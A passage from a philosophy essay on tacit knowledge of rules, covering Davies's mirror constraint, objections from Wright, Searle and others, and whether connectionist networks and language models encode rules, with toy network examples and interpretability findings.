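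The philosopher Gilbert Harman held that perception involves inference all the way back to the stimulation of the retina. He also held that only beliefs can serve as premises, so he counted retinal stimulations as beliefs. Stich was willing to accept the inferences if research supported them, but he denied that only beliefs can serve as premises. He argued that calling every premise a belief would only force psychologists to find a new word for the states that we can report and reason with. On his view, Anna's state for b could serve as a premise for working out how to pronounce "bat" without being something she believes.

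### Concepts

Davies doubted that access to consciousness or integration with other beliefs could distinguish beliefs from subdoxastic states in principle. Stich himself described subdoxastic states as *largely* isolated, and ordinary believers miss many inferences open to them. Access is also hard to define. Suppose a surgeon alters Anna so that, whenever someone asks about the letter b, her state for b makes her believe that b stands for /b/. She can now state the rule and reason with it, but her old state may have become a belief or may only cause one. We can't use access to decide which unless we can already distinguish a state that becomes conscious from one that produces a conscious belief with the same content.

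Davies relied instead on a third difference, about concepts. To believe that the ice is thin, you need the concepts of ice and of thinness, and with those concepts you can also think that the ice is white or that the soup is thin. Evans called this sort of requirement the generality constraint. Tacit knowledge does not have to meet it. A child can sound out "bat" without any concept of a speech sound or of the first position in a string, although we use both concepts to state her rule. In a passage that *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* quotes at length, Evans had already observed that a speaker need not have the concepts we use to specify what she tacitly knows. Philosophers call the content of such a state nonconceptual, meaning that a person can be in the state without having the concepts a theorist uses to specify its content.

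Tacit knowledge of a rule doesn't require the concepts needed to state it, but someone who has those concepts can still have the tacit knowledge. A professor of phonetics has every concept needed to state the rule for b, and she probably reads "bat" with the same kind of mechanism as the child. If tacit knowledge depended on lacking those concepts, she would have lost hers when she learned them.

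*Implicit cognition in relation to the conceptual/nonconceptual distinction* presents an argument that nonconceptual content helps make the state knowledge. The state can count as knowledge because it has content, and the person cannot put that content into words because it is nonconceptual. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes instead that tacit knowledge is not any form of knowledge, because it has no connection with reasons, justification or the speaker's own concepts. The second position is stronger if "knowledge" means what it means in a courtroom or an exam. Content alone is not enough, since an out-of-date map has content but is not knowledge. A person could accept all this and still use the term "tacit knowledge" for a state that has content and guides behaviour, as long as she did not treat the state as a reason the speaker has.

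### Wright's three criticisms

Even if we agree that the states are not beliefs, it is a further claim that the axioms of a theory of meaning describe them. Wright criticised that claim in three ways.

One criticism was that the semantic content of the axioms is unnecessary, since a list of truth conditions with remarks about shared physical states would serve equally well. We could just as well credit the speaker with a state that responds to the shape of the name *a* as with a state whose content is that *a* stands for John.

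Davies can reply with his case of the nutrient-fed memory. The nutrients are also shared causes, but unlike a state with the content of the axiom, they are insensitive to what the sentences mean. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* doubts that this difference makes the system informational and not merely causal. The doubt is reasonable, because Wright wanted the notion of "information about John" explained. But Davies can still distinguish two causal structures that Wright's description, as it stands, does not separate.

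Wright also argued that Evans had failed to interpret all his axioms, because the axiom about combination has no disposition of its own to describe. His objection assumes that every axiom must describe a disposition, which Davies denies. Waights Hickman (2020), in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, points out that Davies identifies tacit knowledge with the structure underlying the dispositions, not with the dispositions themselves.

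The remaining criticism was that philosophers had built their theories of meaning without the data about learning and loss that Evans's account requires. But on Davies's account, they could still construct candidate theories without such data and leave psychologists to find out which one a speaker tacitly knows. Wright hoped for much the same division of labour.

### Wright's alternative and Miller's reply

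Wright himself proposed the comparison with a program that would guide a pigeon home. We don't have to say that the bird knows the program, because the purpose is to understand the bird as a sophisticated mechanism. Wright thought the program should have a finite base, since we have no idea how to build a computer that holds infinitely many independent items of information. Otherwise he left open how the program relates to the bird.

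Miller (1997), in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that this proposal presupposes the mirror constraint and so cannot replace it. Evans's small language makes the claim plausible. The list of 100 axioms and the articulated theory are both finite, so finiteness does not help us choose between them. Wright needs a reason to say that the native speaker embodies the articulated theory and the phrase-book traveller does not. He cannot rule out the lookup table without appealing to the causes of their judgments, and if he appeals to them, he has to say which arrangements of causes correspond to which theory, which is what the mirror constraint specifies.

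The mirror constraint already allows the looser match that Wright could say he wanted, in which several physical states can jointly realise one axiom. The common factor for an axiom can have many parts scattered through the brain, provided that together they serve all and only the right sentences and could change without changing the factors for other axioms. Wright cannot allow just any match, and once he excludes some, he is proposing a version of the constraint.

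### The crane that knows aerodynamics

If a state can be tacit knowledge without being a belief, without requiring concepts and without ever becoming conscious, a great many things may qualify. Jon Cogburn's example is a crane that would tacitly know aerodynamics. It is easy to fill in the details. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ρv²SC,

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed of the wing through it, S is the area of the wing, and C is a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. A theory of the crane's flight uses the value of S every time it yields a prediction about lift, and one pair of wings with that area contributes to every flight. If someone clipped the feathers, S would change, and so would the lift at every speed. The causes in the bird therefore mirror the derivations in the theory, much as they did in Heal's example of the heart.

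Davies excludes this case by requiring that the inputs and outputs represent something. When Anna reads, the input represents a written word and the output represents a pronunciation. Air moving over a wing and the lift that results do not represent anything, so the wings are not tacitly solving an equation.

However, the condition does not exclude the whole crane. The bird's brain probably has states that carry information about how far its body has tilted, and others that specify how far to twist each wing. If a single mechanism connects the two over a wide range of tilts, then the crane tacitly knows a rule for correcting a tilt. I don't find that absurd, because the rule is a modest one about balance. It doesn't involve density or lift, so the crane needs no knowledge of engineering to know it.

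Heal's heart is a harder case. Someone who feeds her heart pretend inputs to predict how other hearts will respond is using the inputs to represent a flight of stairs and her heartbeat to represent theirs. So her heart seems to meet the condition while she uses it this way. Davies could insist that the representing be part of how the system itself works and not depend on someone outside it, but then he would need to explain what makes a state represent something for the system.

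Such accounts vary widely in strictness. Stich suggested that a state represents that p if it resembles the belief that p in some interesting way, for example in its causes or effects. He set no minimum degree of resemblance and thought the right standard depended on the purposes of the research. A theorist could probably count the wings as representing something under a standard this flexible, so the crane is a problem for the criterion only to the extent that representation is easy to achieve.

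### Rules as standards

G. P. Baker and P. M. S. Hacker object to the word "rule" itself. They think of rules as standards that people teach, quote, use to correct one another and appeal to when someone challenges what they have done. Nobody uses a mechanism in the nervous system in these ways. A kettle that switches itself off at boiling point behaves regularly, but it does not use a standard to guide or justify what it does. On this view, nothing counts as a rule, even a hidden one, unless someone has been able to consult or cite it.

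A defender of tacit knowledge can accept most of this. The practice of English readers, not Anna's mechanism, makes /b/ the correct sound for b. The mechanism explains how she conforms to that practice. If it produced /v/ instead, she would tacitly know a different rule and would misread every b-word by the public standard. The criterion doesn't explain why one pronunciation is right, but it was never meant to. It does need some notion of a mechanism working normally, because Anna still has her rules when she is half asleep and misreads "pin" as "pit". But that notion doesn't have to involve social conventions, since doctors also apply it to kidneys.

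The objection also overstates how much a standard depends on words. Waights Hickman discusses an example of Wright's in which small children who cannot yet speak learn chess and play inventively in positions they have never seen. She adds that they would block illegal moves and let legal ones stand. They use the rules of chess as standards although they cannot state any of them. But these children do much more than the mirror constraint requires, since a chess-playing mechanism could meet it without ever objecting to a move.

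### Unconscious content

John Searle objected that states of this kind cannot have content at all. He argued that whenever we think of something, we think of it under some aspect. A thirsty man may want water without wanting H₂O, although water is H₂O. Searle held that only consciousness, and no fact about the man's behaviour or neurons, could determine the aspect under which he wants it. He concluded that an unconscious state has content only if it is the sort of state that could become conscious. A forgotten address meets this condition, but a rule of grammar that no speaker could ever become conscious of does not. On his view, the speaker has only a pattern of neural activity, which linguists describe with a rule.

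The weak step is the claim about neurons. The causes of a speaker's behaviour on Evans's 100 sentences determine whether she has one state for the name a or ten separate entries that mention John, even though the behaviour itself does not. So facts she is never conscious of can settle questions that her judgments leave open. They may not settle every such question, since it is doubtful that anything in Anna's mechanism determines whether it represents b as a shape or as the second letter of the alphabet.

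If the content is nonconceptual, it may not need to be that fine-grained. A defender can accept Searle's principle for beliefs and desires, which present things under concepts, and deny it for the states that produce Anna's pronunciation or Julesz's floating dots. The content of the state may then be less definite than the theorist's wording of the rule. This is a real drawback, but a much smaller one than giving up every explanation in vision science that relies on information nobody can report.

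### Knowledge that reason can use

Waights Hickman defends the rival view that speakers do know the semantic principles of their language. She calls this knowledge implicit rather than tacit. Speakers cannot put most of it into words, but they can combine it with everything else they believe and want, and use it as a reason for what they say and how they interpret others. She also holds that understanding a language consists partly in having this knowledge.

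She argues that a fact can guide us as a reason only if we know it. Suppose a boy stays off a frozen pond because his mother has told him that the ice is too thin. His mother believes it is thick and is trying to trick him, but the ice happens to be too thin. The boy has a true belief, yet it seems wrong to say that the thinness of the ice guided him. On this view, if facts about meaning guide speakers in choosing their words, the speakers must know those facts.

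She then describes cases in which such facts do seem to guide them. David wants to arrange with Natalia to buy a present for Jane, who is sitting at the same table and speaks no Spanish. He suggests going to the market to look for a "regalo", Spanish for "gift". His choice of word makes sense only because of what it means, who knows what it means, and his wish to keep a secret without being rude. In another case, a speaker says "John saw the man with binoculars" and pauses in the right place to show who had the binoculars. The speaker is sensitive to two ways of grouping the words and to how each affects the meaning, although she could not state the principles involved.

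The philosopher Jennifer Hornsby rejects this view. She thinks we intentionally say things to one another, but usually not by intentionally producing certain words. Instead, she thinks we voice our thoughts and hear the meaning in other people's words. Waights Hickman compares ordinary conversation to a chess game in which Mary is thinking only about strategy. If asked why she did not move her rook diagonally, Mary would cite the rule, so the rule was one of her reasons even while she was not thinking about it.

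This gives her an answer to Evans. Semantic knowledge serves only one activity, the use of language, but within that activity it serves any number of purposes. The same is true of knowing how to checkmate with two bishops, and we still count that as knowledge even though it has no use outside chess.

Waights Hickman replies that Stich's example requires the wrong belief. You must believe that Chomsky is mistaken if r *is a rule of your language*, so to infer that he is mistaken you would need to believe that r is a rule of your language, and not only r itself. Chomsky had argued in 1986 that a speaker can know r without knowing that it is a rule of her language. Waights Hickman compares the speaker to a man who unconsciously believes that women are oversensitive. This belief might lead him to dismiss a particular woman's complaint, so it can affect his reasoning. But if his analyst tells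 him that he has the belief, he won't conclude that the analyst is right.

This is a good reply to the Chomsky example, but it does not help with the information about the two retinal images, which is isolated from almost everything, not just from conclusions about itself. Waights Hickman does not claim that such information is knowledge, and she allows that some semantic information may also be merely tacit.

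Her cases also differ in how well they support her view. David can say that "regalo" means gift, so his knowledge is explicit. The speaker with the binoculars is a better case because she cannot state the principles involved. But an opponent could say that a mechanism produces two readings of the sentence, and that the speaker has learned which pause goes with which reading. She would then be sensitive to the ambiguity, but the principle behind it would not be one of her reasons.

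I think the two accounts can both be true, because they concern different questions. Waights Hickman says nothing about how speakers draw on what they know, and a speaker with 20 states could do everything she describes as well as a speaker with 21. Her account, if correct, shows that speakers know what their words mean, but it gives no reason to prefer either of two theories that assign the words the same meanings and differ only in how many states do the combining.

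### Chomsky's later account

Chomsky's later account of the speaker makes much of this dispute unnecessary. From 1986 he used "I-language" for a generative procedure in a person's mind that builds linguistic expressions. On this account, when someone has acquired English, her language faculty is in a certain state, and being in that state is having the procedure. The faculty does not contain knowledge *about* the procedure. Linguists have theories about it, which may be true or false, but a speaker can have the procedure without having such a theory.

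If Chomsky is right, the arguments of Evans and Stich are sound but don't count against his view. No one would expect a procedure to serve many projects or combine with a speaker's beliefs, or ask what justifies the speaker in having it. Chomsky continued to speak of knowing a language, but on his later account this means having the procedure rather than standing in a special relation to a set of true statements.

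Quine's challenge still applies after the change. The "I" in "I-language" stands for internal, individual and *intensional*, and the last of these means that two procedures can differ even if they produce the same results. In arithmetic, x² − 1 and (x − 1)(x + 1) have the same value for every number x, but you compute the first by squaring and the second by multiplying two different factors. Chomsky therefore has to explain what makes it true that a speaker has one procedure rather than an equivalent one. He always denied that the derivation of a sentence describes the steps by which anyone produces or understands it, so he cannot answer by checking whether the speaker goes through those steps in order. The mirror constraint requires one shared cause wherever the procedure uses one rule, but does not require the steps to come in any particular order. It can apply to a speaker whether or not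 we say that she knows anything.

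## Distributed representation and Davies's argument that networks fall short

Davies applied the mirror constraint to neural networks in *Connectionism, Modularity, and Tacit Knowledge* (1989) and *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks* (1990), and argued that it is at best approximately true that such networks tacitly know rules. His target was connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with networks of simple units, and in particular networks with distributed representations. In a distributed representation, each content is represented by a pattern of activation over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many contents.

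The argument has three premises:

1. Strictness: a system tacitly knows a rule only if one causal common factor helps to produce every transition that fits the rule.
2. Syntax: a process can be systematic in this strict way only if its input states have syntactic structure.
3. Context: in a distributed network, no pattern of activation goes with a given content in every context, so the input states have no such structure.

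So a distributed network does not strictly know any rule. Davies says "approximately" because the patterns for one content in different contexts are usually similar.

### Fodor's conditions on syntax

Davies took his notion of syntax, which has nothing to do with word order, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor set three conditions on a syntactic property of a state: it is a physical property, though it may be an abstract one like shape; it correlates with what the state means; and it determines what the state causes, as the geometry of a key determines which locks the key will open.

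The case for the syntax premise is easiest to see in Syst, who has one mechanism for initial b. The mechanism operates on 25 strings and not on the other 100. A mechanism responds only to physical properties, not to meaning as such, so the 25 input states must share a physical property that switches it on and that the other 100 lack. That property correlates with the letter b and determines what happens next, so it meets Fodor's conditions.

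Some networks pass this test easily. In the small network that connects each of Anna's letters directly to its sound, the input unit for b is active for all four b-words and for no others, and its activation produces /b/. Davies's argument therefore applies only to networks in which no single unit stands for b and the pattern that stands for it changes from word to word.

### Coffee in a cup and coffee in a can

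Davies took his evidence for the context premise from Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist. To find what represents coffee in a network that represents a cup of coffee, Smolensky subtracted the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with it. The units in his example stand for small features such as a burnt odour, not for whole things such as coffee. The simplified version below adds a can of ground coffee for comparison.

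| Feature | Cup with coffee | Empty cup | Difference | Can with coffee | Empty can | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Porcelain surface | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Metal surface | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Burnt odour | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
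| Dry brown grains | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two difference columns are both patterns for coffee, but they share only the burnt odour. Their cosine, a standard measure of how closely two patterns align, is 1/√6, or about 0.41, where 1 means the patterns are identical and 0 means they have nothing in common. Smolensky accepted this consequence. He thought a network has a family of related patterns for coffee, one for each context, with no core pattern common to them all.

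Suppose the network has also learned that coffee keeps people awake. When the coffee is in a cup, the network can reach that conclusion through connections from the units for hot liquid and for brown liquid touching porcelain. Those connections do nothing when the coffee is in a can, so the network has to use a connection from the unit for dry grains. Only the connection from the unit for burnt odour works in both cases. The network has something like a rule about coffee, but which connections carry it out depends partly on the container.

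Connectionists call the move from whole concepts to smaller features a dimension shift. We describe the task in terms of coffee and cups, but the exact equations for the network describe the activations of units, which stand for smaller features. Smolensky compared conceptual descriptions to Newtonian physics, which is very accurate for many purposes but not exactly true.

The dimension shift does not by itself make a representation depend on context. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, note that theorists who believe in symbols have long analysed concepts and speech sounds into features. For example, /b/ is a voiced sound made by closing and releasing the lips, and /p/ differs only in being voiceless. These features are finer-grained than the sounds, but they recur in every word that contains the sounds. The context premise also requires that the features for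 a given content change from case to case.

### Level 1.5

One objection to testing a network for rules by looking at its units is that two computers can run the same program on different hardware. Davies could answer with a distinction from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. The vision scientist David Marr had distinguished three levels of explanation for an information-processing system: the function it computes (level 1), the algorithm it uses (level 2), and the hardware (level 3). In *Explanation in Computational Psychology* (1986), Peacocke added a level 1.5, which specifies the information the algorithm draws on but not the algorithm itself.

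Syst and List are the same at level 1 because they compute the same function. They differ at level 1.5 because Syst draws on 15 facts about letters and List draws on 125 facts about strings. A second Syst who worked out the last letter before the first would use a different algorithm from the original, but he would draw on the same 15 facts, so the two would be the same at level 1.5.

Davies placed claims about tacit knowledge at this level. They are therefore more abstract than claims about units and weights and leave the order of the steps open, as Chomsky wanted. But they are still claims about causes, so facts about units and weights can show them to be false. If a network gets from coffee to wakefulness through one set of connections for cups and another for cans, it does not draw on a single piece of information about coffee, even if all its answers are correct.

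### The language of thought

Davies's argument belongs to a larger dispute about whether people think in an inner language. Fodor revived this old idea in *The Language of Thought* (1975). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, he argued that the best scientific theories of psychological activity already assumed such a language, and that this was good reason to believe in it.

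Fodor and Pylyshyn use the idea to argue against connectionism. They point out that anyone who can think a given thought can also think others with related contents. For example, someone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John. They call this the systematicity of thought and explain it by holding that mental representations have parts, which people can recombine. *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma. If connectionists cannot explain systematicity, they lack an adequate theory of the mind's architecture. If they explain it by building a language of thought out of units, they do not have an alternative to the language of thought.

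Davies's argument resembles Fodor and Pylyshyn's but differs in three ways. Systematicity in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense concerns which thoughts someone can have, whereas causal systematicity concerns the causes of transitions. Fodor and Pylyshyn also say that it usually makes little difference to their case whether a network uses single units or patterns over many units, but Davies's argument depends on that distinction. Finally, a network that implemented a language of thought would tacitly know some rules, so it would not count against the view that networks can have such knowledge.

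Davies later used the syntax premise to argue for a language of thought himself. In *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* (1991), he starts from our ordinary view of ourselves as thinkers who have concepts and draw inferences. Someone with the concept of a bachelor can infer that Tom is unmarried from the thought that Tom is a bachelor, and can make the same inference about Dick or Harry. If she makes these inferences because of what they have in common, then they share a single cause. By the syntax premise, her thoughts about Tom, Dick and Harry must share a physical property that this cause responds to, and so they have syntax.

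Davies called this "Aunty's own argument", after a conservative character of Fodor's who would sooner accept connectionism than a language of thought. He revisited the argument in a 1998 chapter, *Language, thought and the language of thought (Aunty's own argument revisited)*. In *Aunty's Argument and Armchair Knowledge* (2004), he describes Aunty as basically a follower of Frege and her argument as relatively non-empirical.

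The conclusion is awkward for connectionists because, if distributed networks lack syntax and the brain is a distributed network, we may not be thinkers in the ordinary sense. Davies discussed this threat, but the 1991 paper claims only a prima facie tension between connectionism and common sense. The tension depends on the claim that inferences of the same form must have a common cause. Schröder (1998), in *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought*, objects that Davies's argument for this claim begs the question. The objection is plausible, because a connectionist could accept that someone reliably infers "unmarried" from "bachelor" but deny that the same mechanism is responsible every time.

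### Is the notion of syntax too weak?

Schröder also argues that Davies's notion of a syntactic property is too weak to show that the input states belong to a language of thought. In the coin-sorting machine, for example, the size of a coin is a physical property that goes with its value and determines which hole it falls through. Coin size therefore meets all three of Fodor's conditions, but coins are not sentences, because they do not have parts that combine to make other coins with related values.

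Fodor and Pylyshyn require such parts, since they hold that representations in a language of thought have combinatorial structure. But having some combinatorial structure may not be enough. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* points out that a mind with one complex symbol among a great many simple ones would not have a language of thought in any interesting sense, and proposes that a language of thought should be roughly as expressive as a natural language.

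This is a good objection to Aunty's argument, but it doesn't refute the syntax premise. Syst's mechanism for b still needs a physical property to respond to, whether or not that property belongs to a language. The objection does make the rest of the 1989 and 1990 argument harder to defend. If any physical property can count as syntax, a critic who claims that distributed networks have none must rule out every property that the patterns for b might share, including ones that are not visible in any single unit.

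### Networks and look-up tables

Schröder's other main objection is that the criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables. Neither has a separate common cause for each rule, so by Davies's standard neither has tacit knowledge of any rules. Schröder understandably finds this counterintuitive. A look-up table is another form of List, whereas in a distributed network the same weights help to produce many outputs, and changing one weight may slightly alter the pronunciation of dozens of strings.

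Davies has a partial answer. A network and a pure lookup table can both fail the criterion without being alike. He also thought that claims of tacit knowledge could be approximately true of networks, whereas they are not even approximately true of a pure lookup table. But the strict criterion does not explain how close a system must come for such a claim to be approximately true.

Schröder instead proposes a modified version of causal systematicity, which he connects with the idea that several dispositions can have the same categorical base. A categorical base is the underlying structure that explains why something has a disposition. In a copper wire, for example, the free movement of electrons is the base of two dispositions, conducting electricity well and conducting heat well.

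We can apply this idea to a network that has learned to pronounce Syst's strings. It has one disposition to produce /b/ for initial b and another to produce /p/ for initial p, and the same weights may be the base of both. An amended criterion of this kind requires a common base for all the transitions that fit a rule, but allows that base to serve other rules too. A look-up table still fails, because each entry has its own base. Schröder concludes that a rule might be psychologically real without being causally efficacious on its own. In the network, the weights would cause the pronunciations, and the rule for b would describe one of the things they dispose the network to do.

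The amended criterion distinguishes networks from tables, but it may no longer distinguish between equivalent theories. If one base can serve any number of rules, then the weights that serve as the base for the rules b and at may serve equally well for the rules ba and t, since the network has the dispositions that both theories describe. Davies ruled this out by requiring a separate state for each rule. The amended criterion also needs some limit on what counts as a base, or Ben's whole brain would qualify as the base for the rule for b.

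The connectionist David Rumelhart hoped that a single process would produce both rule-like behaviour and exceptions. Such a process might count as knowledge of the rules under Schröder's version of the criterion, but under Davies's it counts only if each rule has its own separable part of the process.

### Distributed patterns that do not depend on context

Smolensky's coffee shows that distributed patterns can depend on context. It does not show that they must, and a network with only two units is enough to prove that they need not. Suppose that each part of a word contributes a fixed pair of activations:

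b = (1, 1), p = (−1, −1), at = (1, −1), in = (−1, 1)

To represent a word, we add the pairs for its parts. For "bat" this gives (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0).

| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 + unit 2 | Unit 1 − unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bat | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| bin | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| pat | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| pin | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The sum of the two units is positive for exactly the words that begin with b. An output unit that gives each of them a weight of ½, and applies the usual function that replaces negative sums with zero, has an activation of 1 for "bat" and "bin" and 0 for "pat" and "pin". Another output unit, with weights of ½ and −½, has an activation of 1 for the words that end in "at" and 0 for the other two. Each output unit can change without the other, so the network has a separate common factor for each rule even though the representation is fully distributed. An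 investigator who looked at one unit at a time would miss this and think the network had memorised whole words, because unit 1 is positive only for "bat" and negative only for "pin".

Now suppose that the words have the same four pairs in a different order: "bat" is (2, 0), "bin" is (−2, 0), "pat" is (0, 2) and "pin" is (0, −2). To turn "bat" into "pat", we add (−2, 2), but to turn "bin" into "pin" we add (2, −2), which is the opposite. No single output unit can now pick out the b-words. If it has weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant k, it must satisfy

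The inequalities 2w₁ + k > 0 and −2w₁ + k > 0 together require k > 0, while 2w₂ + k ≤ 0 and −2w₂ + k ≤ 0 together require k ≤ 0.

The network could solve the problem with two more units in between, one that responds to "bat" and one that responds to "bin", both connected to the output for /b/. It would then have a list, and Davies's argument correctly excludes networks of this sort. The two b-words share a physical property, since unit 2 is at zero for both, but that property does not count as syntax because nothing in the network responds to it.

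Smolensky later generalised the additive scheme so that a network could also represent which position each part occupies. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, describes the core claim of such attempts as being that connectionist models can have a combinatorial syntax, with processes sensitive to it, without being classical. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that a real constituent has to be present whenever the whole is, and that a pattern recoverable from a sum is not present in that way. In the example above, the pair (1, 1) never appears on the units, but the output unit for /b/ still responds to it. If syntax is whatever determines what a state causes, it is hard to see why the pair also has to appear by itself.

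### The same direction in different contexts

Whether large networks develop additive codes is an empirical question. In a language model, the activations at a given point form a long vector, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. A content x has a direction that does not depend on context if adding x to any context c moves the vector in about the same way:

v(c with x) − v(c) ≈ d, with the same d for every c.

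This is Smolensky's subtraction, with the opposite prediction about the result. Researchers call the general idea the linear representation hypothesis.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, reports evidence of recurring contents. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced its computation using a second, more interpretable network trained to imitate parts of the model. Components for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, alongside components specific to each language. When the researchers replaced the components for opposites with components for synonyms, the model tended to give a synonym in each language. A change of language is a large change of context, so this is substantial evidence against the context premise. The evidence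 is limited because the second network only approximates the model and misses some of its computation.

The methods can also make a model's representation of a content look less regular than it is. Chanin and colleagues, in *A is for Absorption* (2024), studied how models represent the first letter of a word. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break a vector into a few recurring components. One component seemed to stand for words beginning with s, but it did not activate for some of them, such as "short", because a component for that word had taken over its role. A simpler method, which looks for a direction that separates words by their first letter, worked well. An investigator who relied on the autoencoder alone might wrongly conclude that the model's rule had arbitrary exceptions, when the autoencoder had produced them.

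Other results count against the simplest version of the hypothesis. Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), found that several models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and that moving a model's internal state to a different point on the circle changes its answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Monday has a regular place on the circle rather than an independent direction, and a mechanism could respond to that place. Davies's argument requires that the representation of Monday vary with context, which does not follow from its lacking an independent direction.

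Research on truth comes closer to supporting him. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler tried to explain why a direction that separates true from false statements such as "Paris is in France" often fails for negated statements such as "Paris is not in France". They found that two directions, g and h, account for most of the difference:

v ≈ m + tg + tsh

Here m is an average for statements on the topic, t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Changing a statement from false to true therefore adds 2(g + h) if it is affirmative and 2(g − h) if it is negated. The change depends on context, as Smolensky would expect, but it includes 2g in both cases, so a mechanism that responded to g and ignored h would work for both kinds of statement.

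The strongest evidence for the context premise comes from long conversations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen and colleagues found directions that separated factual from non-factual statements at the start of a conversation. By the end, statements on either side could have moved to the other. The change mostly affected information relevant to the conversation and left general information in place. It also occurred when the model only processed a conversation that another model had written.

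The direction may have come to represent something different, as a context-dependent code would allow. Or it may have represented something like "what to assert here" from the beginning, and the conversation changed what the model would assert. The general information stayed stable, which favours the second explanation, since a change in what the direction represents should affect every statement. But the two explanations are hard to separate by reading activations alone.

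Together, these results show that the context premise is false as a general claim about distributed networks, though it may still hold for many particular contents. They do not show that language models tacitly know rules. A content may be represented by the same direction in every context while separate mechanisms read that direction in different cases, much as the modified List has 25 separate instructions for initial b.

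### Strict and graded readings

The remaining premise is that the criterion should be read strictly, so that one common factor must serve every case of the rule and no others. If the criterion is graded instead, a system can know a rule to a greater or lesser degree, depending on how much a common factor contributes causally. Budding's weakened condition is one proposal for relaxing the strict reading.

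The strict reading can be met even if the patterns for b differ slightly from word to word, as long as one mechanism responds to all of them in the same way. A computer chip, for example, treats any voltage within a certain range as a 1. If the mechanism's inputs sum to 0.9 for "bat" and 1.1 for "bin", and any sum above 0.5 produces /b/, then the transitions are strictly systematic even though the patterns are only approximately the same. The patterns share the physical property of producing a sum above 0.5, and Fodor allowed syntactic properties to be this abstract.

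A strict criterion is also easier to satisfy when the rule covers fewer cases. Livet (1995) argues in *Connexionnisme et fonctionnalisme* that networks can combine contents within the context of their training, and are systematic relative to some domain. Suppose a network has one mechanism for 22 of the 25 strings that begin with b, and treats the other three separately. It has tacit knowledge, in the strict sense, of a rule for b that covers those 22 strings. Since causal systematicity is always relative to a pattern, Davies could accept this without changing the criterion.

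But this does not help when shared and string-specific connections both contribute to each case. Suppose that in another network a shared mechanism provides 88 per cent of the push towards /b/ for all 25 strings, and connections specific to each string provide the rest. If every string needs both contributions, there is no smaller set of cases for which the shared mechanism works alone. On the strict reading, this network, like List, has no rule for b, even though the shared mechanism provides most of the push in every case. Brains may well work like this, in which case the strict reading would imply that nobody tacitly knows the rules of their language. The theory could then not use tacit knowledge to explain the difference between Anna and Ben, as it was meant to do.

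A graded reading avoids this result, but it needs a measure of degree, and a single score can't distinguish some networks that work differently. The network that handles 22 of the 25 strings through a shared mechanism and the other three separately would score 88 per cent, the same as the network that mixes two influences in every string. Yet damage to the shared mechanism would affect the two networks differently. The measure also has to count shared causes and ignore resemblance, or the modified List would get a perfect score for his 25 identical instructions.

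The more serious problem with a graded reading of the criterion is that Quine's challenge can return. Suppose a network's reading of "bat" depends about equally on a mechanism for b and a mechanism for ba. On a strict reading of the criterion, the network knows neither rule. On a graded reading, the two theories get nearly the same score, and it may be wrong to insist that the network really knows one of them. But Quine doubted that the question made sense for any speaker, while on a graded reading it lacks an answer only for systems whose causes are divided in this way. For Anna and Ben, whose scores would be far apart, the answer is the same as before.

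## Turning the criterion into interventions on a neural network

An experimenter tests the mirror constraint on a network by changing something inside the network and checking whether the right outputs change. Lam (2022), in *Explanations in AI as Claims of Tacit Knowledge*, connects such experiments to the older debate about grammar. Lam argues that every explanation of an AI system's behaviour expresses a rule. If we can locate that rule inside the system, we can take the system to have tacit knowledge of it.

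Lam uses this idea to sort methods for explaining AI. LIME, a popular method, makes many small changes to an input, records how the output responds, and fits a simple formula to the results. Lam thinks this gives only a statistical argument for the explanation. A method that uses only inputs and outputs must give the same explanation for any two networks that produce the same output for every input tested, even if one has a rule and the other a list. Lam prefers methods in the style of the researcher Chris Olah, who looks for interpretable components inside a network.

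Budding points out that Lam does not show that any network has tacit knowledge. She adds that a claim of tacit knowledge can predict the effects of targeted interventions, whereas a claim of conformity implies nothing about a network's insides. The difficulty is finding interventions for which a rule and a list predict different results.

### Two networks for 125 strings

Networks that correspond to Syst and List are easy to build. Let the first letter of a string be b, d, k, p or t, the second a, e, i, o or u, and the third g, l, m, n or s. This gives 125 strings, including "bam", "den" and "dam". Both networks have 15 letter units as input and 15 sound units as output. For "bam", the letter units for b, a and m have an activation of 1 and the other twelve have an activation of 0.

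In the rule network, a connection of weight 1 links each letter unit to its sound unit. The list network is a larger version of Ben's, with 125 string units between the letters and the sounds. Each string unit adds up its own letters and subtracts 2, so it responds only to its own string. It then activates that string's three sounds. The two networks give identical outputs for all 125 strings.

### Ablation and patching

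The simplest intervention is ablation. The experimenter runs the network on a set of inputs, sets some units to 0, runs it again, and notes which outputs have changed. This is a controlled version of the losses that Evans hoped to learn from. Ablating the string unit for "bam" makes the list network fail on that string alone, while no unit in the rule network has such a narrow effect.

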